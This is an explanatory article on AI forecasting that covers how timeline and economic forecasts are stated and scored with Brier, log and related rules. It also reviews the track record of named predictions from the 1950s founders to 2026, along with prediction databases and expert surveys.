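# How confident to be about the future of AI: the record of forecasts on AGI, takeoff speed and economic impact, and methods for holding uncertain ones

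## What forecasts about AI claim and how they are scored

Company heads, researchers, economists, governments and hobbyists who compete for accuracy all forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, by when, and how it will affect the economy and daily life. Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Definitions vary so much that a date for AGI means little unless the forecaster also gives the definition used.

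Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ widely. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two forecasts in *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026. Forecasts of AI's economic effects also vary widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites both Amodei's suggestion that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years and a Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise GDP by just 1.5% by 2035.

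### Three questions in one debate

Forecasters answer different questions about AI. One is when AI will reach a stated milestone. Another is how long takeoff will last, meaning the period from AI that can do most AI research to AI far beyond human ability. A short takeoff is called "fast" and a long one "slow". A third question is what will happen to output, jobs and wages once very capable AI exists. Karger and colleagues divide the questions similarly, but with policy in place of takeoff.

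A forecaster can be confident about one of these questions and deeply uncertain about another, and can expect slow progress on one and fast progress on another. Eli Lifland is an author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that places an explosion in AI ability in 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in early 2026, Lifland compares personal judgement with the group's mathematical model. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Lifland's median for it was about a year and a half later than the model's. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Lifland's median was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out automated hardware research and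 the wider automation of the economy. Lifland therefore expects the Automated Coder to arrive later than in the model, but expects faster progress after that.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey are fairly optimistic about AI progress but expect only slightly faster economic growth. On average they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and even in the moderate scenario AI does almost all freelance coding jobs that take an experienced person five days. Yet their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, against a typical medium-run baseline of 2.0%. They were much less sure how the most capable AI would affect growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, puts their 80% interval for growth in 2050 at 1% to 7% if progress is rapid. Erdil's view is nearly the opposite, with advanced AI arriving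 late but possibly having a much larger effect on growth. In work that Karger and colleagues cite, Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives.

Forecasters can give the same headline number and still disagree about the probabilities behind it. Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance of very capable AI by 2030 and an 80% chance of a growth boom if it arrives. Ben gives an 80% chance of the AI and a 10% chance of a boom if it arrives. Leaving aside booms with other causes, both put the chance of a boom at 8%. If the AI arrives, Ana's probability of a boom rises to 80% and Ben's to 10%.

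The 80% and the 10% are conditional forecasts, which means each gives a probability on the assumption that something else occurs. Karger and colleagues asked for such forecasts to find out where experts disagree. They found that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI does to an economy, and less of it from different beliefs about the pace of AI. They name Cunningham (2025) as the clearest advocate of the opposite view. The finding may overstate the economic share because the survey offered only three broad scenarios, so two people who imagine quite different AI systems in the "rapid" scenario will be counted as disagreeing about economics.

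Whether a forecast has missed also depends on its conditions. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows development, that condition fails, and a late milestone is only weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

### A date as a spread of probability

In forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a milestone. It assigns a probability to each year and may assign some to the milestone never being reached. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely date. An 80% interval usually runs from the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which it has a 90% chance. The remaining 10% on the late side, called the tail, can stretch over decades.

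For AI milestones, the mode nearly always comes before the median. Suppose a milestone has a 15% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. Year 1 gets 15%, year 2 gets 15% of the remaining 85%, or 12.75%, and year 3 gets 10.8%. The figures keep shrinking because the milestone can arrive in a given year only if it did not arrive earlier, so year 1 is the most likely single year. The cumulative probability is 48% after four years and 56% after five, and it does not reach 90% until year 15. The same belief therefore has a mode of next year, a median five years away and an 80% interval that runs from year 1 to year 15.

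In a realistic timeline, the yearly chance starts lower, because the technology is not ready, and then climbs. This moves the peak a few years later, but the distribution is still lopsided, because the milestone cannot arrive before today and there is no limit to how late it can arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, has published such a curve for AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Forethought, its peak is in 2028, its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet he gives the milestone only a 27% chance of arriving by its most likely year.

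Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can make the forecast seem to have changed more than it did. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still the modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. By January 2026 the median was the end of 2030. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with a new median, as the AI Futures Project complained. The median had moved later by about two and a half years, less than that comparison suggested.

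Ord thinks a single number cannot convey a forecast, because almost everyone who is told "four years" hears "between three and five". Most people treat a named year as the date from which they can complain that the forecast was wrong. Ord's own median for AI able to transform the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast has to contain a number before anyone can grade it. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, depending on context. They also describe how forecasters who appear to be wrong defend themselves by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A published timeline lets readers check the second defence. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance to dates after 2040 can fairly point to that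 30% in 2041, but one who named only a single year cannot add a chance of later dates afterwards.

Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. Each expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. Those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues.

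Tetlock graded the experts on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Forecasts can easily be calibrated without discriminating between events that will happen and events that won't. Suppose that thirty of a hundred questions about AI turn out "yes". A forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which thirty to expect. The 30% is the base rate, the frequency of "yes" in the whole group. Forecasting the weather from long-run climate averages has the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe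 such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, their word for how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. They endorse making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

Forecasters can also tell likely events from unlikely ones but badly overstate their confidence. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tabulated 85 rain forecasts that had this fault. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. This fault is easier to correct than giving the same answer every time, because a reader who knows the record can take "90%" from these forecasters to mean 50%, while no similar adjustment would help with a hundred identical answers of 30%.

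### Two scores, worked on five forecasts

A score turns a set of forecasts and outcomes into one number. For N yes-or-no questions, let p be the stated probability of "yes", and let o be 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. The Brier score is the average squared gap:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Brier himself summed over both outcomes, which doubles every figure, but the numbers here use the simpler scale. The log score depends only on q, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If p is the probability given to a yes, then q is p after a yes and 1 − p after a no.

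Log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln q

Lower is better here too, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693. Some writers, including Gneiting and Raftery, flip the signs so that higher is better.

The five forecasts below are invented.

| Forecast for the coming year | Stated | Happened? | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model passes a named coding benchmark | 80% | Yes | 0.040 | 0.223 |
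| A named company releases a new flagship model | 90% | Yes | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| US unemployment goes above 7% | 10% | No | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Congress passes a licensing law for large models | 30% | No | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| A general household robot goes on sale | 99% | No | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| **Average** | | | **0.226** | **1.079** |

Four of the five forecasts are good, but the fifth accounts for over four-fifths of the total penalty under either score. By the Brier score, this forecaster does slightly better than someone who says 50% to everything (0.226 against 0.25), but does much worse by the log score (1.079 against 0.693).

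The two scores disagree because they treat near-certainty differently. If the forecaster had said 99.9% about the robot, the Brier average would have risen only from 0.226 to 0.230, while the log average would have risen from 1.08 to 1.54. At 100%, the Brier average would still be 0.230, but the log average would be infinite and would stay infinite however accurate later forecasts were. Which treatment is better depends on what is at stake. For someone deciding whether to buy insurance, the difference between 99% and 99.9% is a tenfold difference in risk, and the log score reflects this.

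Both scores depend on discrimination as well as calibration. In the example of a hundred questions with thirty yeses, always answering 30% earns a Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster might split the questions into forty likely ones, of which 24 resolve yes, and sixty unlikely ones, of which 6 do. Answering 60% for the first group and 10% for the second is just as well calibrated, and improves the score to 0.15. If the same forecaster answers 100% for the likely group and still 10% for the unlikely one, the score is 0.214. The questions are sorted as well as before, but overconfidence makes the score slightly worse than answering 30% every time.

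Brier's example of ten rain forecasts scores 0.095, against 0.21 for stating the 30% base rate each time. The forecasts therefore closed about 55% of the gap between the base-rate score and a perfect score of 0. Comparing against the base rate matters because a raw score depends heavily on how hard the questions were. A commentator who predicts every year that the economy will not double can get a near-perfect Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations.

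### Why honesty pays under both scores

Brier worried about forecasters who played the scoring system instead of saying what they thought. Under his score that does not help them. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is b and announces p. The expected Brier score, by the forecaster's own lights, is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The forecaster's choice of p does not affect the last term, b(1 − b). The first term is zero when p equals b and positive otherwise, so announcing the true belief gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. For a forecaster whose belief is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for announcing 70%, 0.30 for announcing 100%, and 0.25 for announcing 50%.

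For the log score, the expected value is −b ln p − (1 − b) ln(1 − p). Its slope is zero where b/p = (1 − b)/(1 − p), which again happens only at p = b. A forecaster who believes 70% and announces 70% has an expected score of 0.61, and announcing 90% instead worsens it to 0.76. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule strictly proper when only the honest forecast gives the best expected score, as is the case for both rules.

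Many scoring rules that look sensible do not reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. One such rule uses the absolute difference between p and the outcome, rather than its square. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a gap of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery show the same flaw in the linear score, which rewards forecasts in proportion to the probability placed on what happened.

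Timelines can also be scored with a proper scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score. It takes the Brier score for whether the milestone will have happened by each date and adds these scores up over time. This gives credit for near misses. If a milestone arrives in 2030, a forecaster who put all their probability on 2029 gets a penalty of one year, and one who put it all on 2040 gets a penalty of ten. The log score would give both an infinite penalty. News coverage tends to use a cruder test, which is whether the milestone arrived in the year the forecast rated most likely. Kokotajlo's curve would probably fail that test even if every probability in it were right.

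### What one record can show

Ana can be well calibrated even if an event she gave a 5% chance happens. A calibrated forecaster who makes twenty independent forecasts at 5% has a 64% chance of seeing at least one come true, about an 8% chance of seeing three or more, and about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing five or more. Five in twenty would therefore be strong evidence of poor calibration.

What a single outcome can do is shift trust from one forecaster to another. If Ben gave the same event 20%, it was four times as probable on Ben's view as on Ana's. That factor, the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave, is the likelihood ratio. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Ben by 4 to 1. Someone who had trusted Ana 3 to 1 should now lean to Ben by 4 to 3, which is not much of a lean. Had the event failed to happen, the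 ratio would have been 95 to 80, a slight gain for Ana. (How far to move one's own probability on fresh evidence is a larger matter, with the same arithmetic inside it.)

The difference between two forecasters' log scores on a question is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so adding the differences over independent questions is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Gneiting and Raftery relate proper scores to Bayes factors, the statistical name for such ratios.

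A year without the milestone provides little evidence on this measure. In March 2026 Kokotajlo's curve gave about a 10% chance of arrival within a year, and a sceptic might have given 1%. If the year passes without the milestone, the ratio favours the sceptic by only 99 to 90, whereas arrival would favour Kokotajlo by 10 to 1. The evidence from several such years adds up slowly, and it counts less against a forecaster with a broad distribution than against one who was sure of a particular year.

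Small differences in skill take even longer to show. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance to events that happen 80% of the time, and a rival gives them 70%. On average, it takes about 116 independent questions before the evidence favours the better forecaster by 20 to 1. Half a dozen dated predictions from a public figure are far too few to reach that ratio, unless the predictions were extreme.

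Ten forecasts count as ten separate tests of a forecaster only if their outcomes are independent. Suppose Ana gives each of ten AI benchmarks a 20% chance of being beaten within the year, Ben gives each 60%, and all ten are beaten. Each outcome favours Ben by 3 to 1, and multiplying the ten ratios gives odds of 59,049 to 1. But if a single advance in training methods moved all ten benchmarks together, they amount to roughly one test, and the fair ratio is closer to 3 to 1. A standard formula gives the effective number of tests as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of questions and r is the correlation between their outcomes. For ten questions with a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2.

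A large number of forecasts can amount to far fewer separate tests, because forecasts made on Tuesday and Wednesday about the same election share one outcome. Tetlock and colleagues report that in a tournament the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, the best algorithms of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, were on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. That percentage covers 2011 through 2013, when the tournament posed more than 200 questions, so the separate tests number in the hundreds. That is still a solid number, because the questions ranged from oil prices to the leadership of Zimbabwe and few of them had a common cause.

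Forecasting questions about AI are seldom independent of each other. Benchmark results, the length of coding tasks that models can finish and the revenue of AI companies all depend partly on how fast the underlying models improve. Whether forecasters expected fast progress or a slowdown will therefore make them right or wrong about most of these questions at once. Their record may look like dozens of separate tests, but much of it reflects a single prediction about the pace of progress.

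## Predictions by named people, from the 1950s to 2026

The best-known forecasts about AI are statements by famous people that give a date but rarely a probability. A forecast without a probability has no Brier score, so the only way to check it is to compare its exact wording with what had happened by the deadline. Some of the most quoted predictions were milder in context than their reputation suggests, and a journalist may have invented the most extreme one.

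### The founders' forecasts, 1957 to 1970

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote a talk that Simon gave in November 1957. In it, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, quoted in the blog Conversable Economist (2020). He predicted that a digital computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

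IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. No computer had produced the theorem he predicted by 1967 either. His music and psychology predictions are too loosely worded to grade with much confidence. In the same talk, he said that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked the predictions two years before they fell due. He found that the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The researcher Herbert Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Dreyfus called that prediction totally discredited.

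Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date this prediction to 1965, but it first appeared in 1960. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many such predictions and read them in context. In the passage containing the twenty-year forecast, Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. So he was forecasting what machines would be able to do, not that they would take every job. The forecast still failed, because no machine in 1980 came close to being able to do all human work.

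The most extreme quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Brad Darrach reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as fit to roam the moon for months when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's own writing from 1967 is a safer source. He was convinced that "within a generation" few parts of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". That was also wrong, but judged against today's AI, it was off by decades less than the *Life* quotation.

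In Muehlhauser's reading, optimism about human-level AI peaked from 1956 to about 1973 and was far from universal even then. This does not support the common account of AI's history as one long run of hype. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all. When John McCarthy and Minsky pressed their optimism on John Pierce of Bell Labs at a 1961 panel, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

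A second boom came in the early 1980s, but its promoters were mostly selling expert systems, narrow programs for jobs such as configuring computer orders. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn colleagues against overselling. The famous early failed predictions therefore came from a few people over about fifteen years. They are good evidence about how those people reasoned, but weaker evidence about a forecast made today by someone else using different methods.

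### Dreyfus and the chess machine

Dreyfus was right that Simon's schedule would fail, but his own claims about chess did badly too. His most quoted claim was that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Within about two years he had lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) describes arranging the game and seeing Dreyfus "very roundly trounced". Dreyfus replied that the sentence was a statement of fact about programs at the time, not a prediction. Even that is doubtful, because an earlier program by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*.

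Elsewhere in the 1965 report, Dreyfus did forecast limits for digital computers. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and put chess and go in one that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent". He wrote that the boundary of what they could do was "near", and that significant progress beyond it would need "computers of an entirely different sort". Digital computers have since beaten the best players at both games, with Deep Blue in chess and other machines in go from 2016 onwards.

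Muehlhauser nevertheless finds Dreyfus's critique impressive in hindsight, and thinks it was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often used "digital computer" carelessly to mean one programmed in the style of the day. His mistake was to conclude that because those methods would fail, any method on a digital computer would fail. Papert objected to this inference at the time. When one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable, without asking whether a computer with a million times the capacity might do better.

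The same distinction applies to today's sceptics. A sceptic may be right that current techniques have a particular flaw, but that flaw may be weak evidence of what AI will be unable to do in ten years.

### Recent promises and dismissals

Deadlines have become shorter since 2016. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, software could match radiologists at some narrow tasks in reading scans, but hospitals still needed radiologists. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020.

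The table below covers predictions that fell due in 2025 and 2026. Most of the wording comes from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection in which Taylor also grades older predictions.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed; a newer OpenAI model led to a solution in September 2026 |
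| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No single system solves more than four of a list of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Held |
| Eric Schmidt, mid-2025 | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" are likely within a year | Mid-2026 | Largely borne out |
| Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, July 2025 | Schmidt's forecast is "pure fantasy" | Mid-2026 | Wrong |
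| Elon Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met by early December |

Amodei's prediction is hard to grade because he did not say whose code he meant or how to measure it. Taylor marks it false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure, presumably because a programmer can hand over most of the typing to AI and still do most of the work. In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with, a much narrower claim than most people understood him to be making in March. A fair verdict is that he was roughly right about Anthropic, one of the most AI-heavy workplaces in the world, but wrong about programming as a whole.

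Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the mathematics forecast shortly before AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called the medals "awfully impressive" but dismissed Schmidt's forecast. Contest problems call for different skills from research, and by their count AI working alone had proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture in 1996.

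Less than a year later, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry, according to Fortune (2026). In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed. A mathematician quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) thought it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role. An even bigger result followed on 8 September, when OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

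Schmidt's wording is still open to dispute, because people chose the problems and a system that settles famous conjectures may lack other things that make a mathematician world-class. But "pure fantasy" implied almost no chance of what happened. If it meant a chance of about 1%, the outcome favours, by 20 to 1, someone who gave Schmidt's forecast a 20% chance.

Marcus did much better with the list of tasks, which came from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus said that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025, and that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor judges that AI could perhaps pass one, on reading comprehension. Marcus was therefore right about a varied set of tasks but wrong about mathematics, in forecasts from the same year. Neither result is much evidence about whether to trust sceptics in general.

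### Ninety-five predictions in one database

The impression anecdotes like these give depends on which ones a writer picks. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to be more systematic. They worked from a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance in a probability statement, or the median expert's answer in a survey.

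The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions that the study treats as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from past failures. They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a suggestion that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die. The data did not support it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

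The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database had no column for expertise. The study had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown:

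| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but they do look different. The original finding does not show that expertise is worthless in this field, though people still cite it as proof. The corrected table does not show that experts are more accurate either, because it compares the dates people predicted, not how close they came.

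The 15-to-25-year cluster remains after the correction for every group except "others". It has contributed to the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. But if human-level AI arrives in 2030, a prediction of "twenty years" was wrong in 1960, 1980 and 2000 and right in 2010. Most of the predictions in the database are recent enough that they could still turn out right. The research group AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives their median date, on Armstrong's method, as 2030, which is also the median Kokotajlo gave in 2026 for AI that equals top experts.

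The same cleaned data support Muehlhauser's view that the founders were unusual. Six predictions from before 1980 all gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Predictions from before and after 2000 otherwise look alike. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

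### Why public predictions lean early and sound too sure

People who expect AI to succeed soon are more likely to spend their careers on it, so a field's experts will be more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders. The AI Impacts data fit this. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Some of the gap could reflect better knowledge, but AGI researchers had no working AGI to learn from, and self-selection seems the more likely explanation for most of it.

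A second filter is that people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so publicly. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will have no reason to. The predictions in the books will therefore have a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten writers is about 2050. The effect is smaller in real data. Surveys, which also reach people with nothing striking to say, gave median dates roughly a decade later than the public statements of similar groups.

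AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that recording short-term predictions moves the median earlier by less than a decade, and that drawing on especially optimistic groups can move it earlier by around two decades. These are rough estimates from before the recent boom. Adding thirty years to every executive's forecast would misuse them, because nobody has shown that the bias is as large now, and a shift of that size would completely override a forecast only two years ahead.

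Incentives probably add to the effect. A company head who says that AGI is close can more easily raise money and hire. It is hard to tell how far this distorts any one forecast, because company heads also see unreleased models and may know things that outsiders do not. Critics have incentives too. Papert complained that many people praised Dreyfus because they liked his conclusions and did not care about his arguments, and recalled that the *New Yorker* had gleefully repeated the story of the ten-year-old who beat the chess program. An expert who predicts moderate progress over an uncertain period gets less attention than either the company heads or the critics.

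Forecasters also claim to know the date very precisely, which none of this explains. Psychologists call the habit of setting ranges too narrow overprecision. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey measured it in more than 13,000 forecasts of stock-market returns, which they collected from American finance executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time but contained it only 36% of the time.

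The mathematician I. J. Good's AI forecasts, which Muehlhauser reproduces, show the same fault. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he named 1978 for machines that would set off an explosion in science. In 1970 he forecast an ultraintelligent machine in "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004. The central date was now about fifteen years later than in the first two forecasts, but the range was still only twenty years wide. The machine did not arrive in either range or in 1978. John McCarthy went to the other extreme in 1977 with "five to 500 years", a range so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong but gave little help to anyone making a decision.

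Armstrong and Sotala point out that feedback is one of the main conditions for good expert judgement, and that people who forecast human-level AI usually get none. Finance executives, by contrast, find out each year how the market did. Armstrong and Sotala add that experts are better at forecasting work that needs only time and money than at forecasting new insights. Anyone who forecasts AGI from computing power alone assumes that no new insights are needed, and many of the forecasters in the database never argued for that assumption.

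### Counting the hits as well as the misses

A list of failed AI predictions is weak evidence of how reliable AI predictions are, because it leaves out the ones that came true, and a failure rate can't be calculated without the total. These lists also favour pessimists, whether or not they are more accurate. A prediction that AI will do something by a certain date is shown to be wrong if the date passes and it hasn't happened, but a prediction that AI will never do something looks correct until AI does it.

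Taylor's collection is fairer than most, since it includes Marcus's correct prediction and one of Taylor's own mistakes, a 2023 guess that underestimated language models. Of the twelve predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or mostly false. Taylor warns that this is a convenience sample, and that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive progress.

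A better test is to grade every prediction one forecaster has made. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them all. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, which is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. A selective list of real examples could make this record look much better or worse than it is.

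The report's authors grade their own predictions, so the grades deserve some suspicion, especially the partial hits. Up to the 2024 edition, counting partial hits as half, predictions about products and company behaviour scored 75%, those about research scored 63%, and those about investment and geopolitics scored only 38% each. Many of the misses were too early rather than wrong in direction. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. McLau's 60% forecast of a Millennium Prize solution was also too early, by a little over eight months.

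A forecast that comes true later than predicted is still wrong, and an investor or a government that acted on the earlier date could have lost a lot of money. Forecasters should use later dates and wider ranges if their predictions usually come true a year or two late, and find another method if their predictions never come true.

The authors gave no probabilities, so their 48% hit rate cannot show whether they were overconfident. They were well calibrated if they thought each prediction had about an even chance, but if they were 80% sure of each, they should have had about 55 hits instead of 33.

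## How surveys, tournaments and expert panels have done

Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid several of the problems with famous predictions. The organisers fix the questions in advance, put them to many people and keep every answer, so anyone can later score the dull forecasts along with the striking ones. For AI, this record goes back about ten years.

### Two early tests

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The researchers estimated how many years it would be until AI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being able to do each one. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers about six and a half years later. By Levermore's count AI could do ten of the tasks by then, and the researchers had expected about nine.

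Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore also rescored their forecasts with all the waiting times lengthened or shortened. Multiplying the times by 1.2 worsens the score to 0.25, and dividing them by 1.2 worsens it to 0.24. With a factor of 1.5, the scores are 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. The researchers therefore had the overall pace about right, and correcting their forecasts for hype or excessive caution would have made them less accurate.

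The researchers' score looks less impressive next to the 0.215 that a forecaster would have scored by giving every task the base rate of 31% (10 of 32 tasks). The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because nobody knew the base rate in 2016 and Levermore's rounding of the probabilities adds 5–10% to their penalty. Still, they were much better at guessing how many tasks AI would master than which ones. They gave AI at least even odds of winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds and folding laundry as well as people do, but Levermore counts none of these as achieved. They thought good Python code and good answers to open-ended questions would probably take ten years, but language models could already produce both. AI had moved faster than they expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics, so their errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

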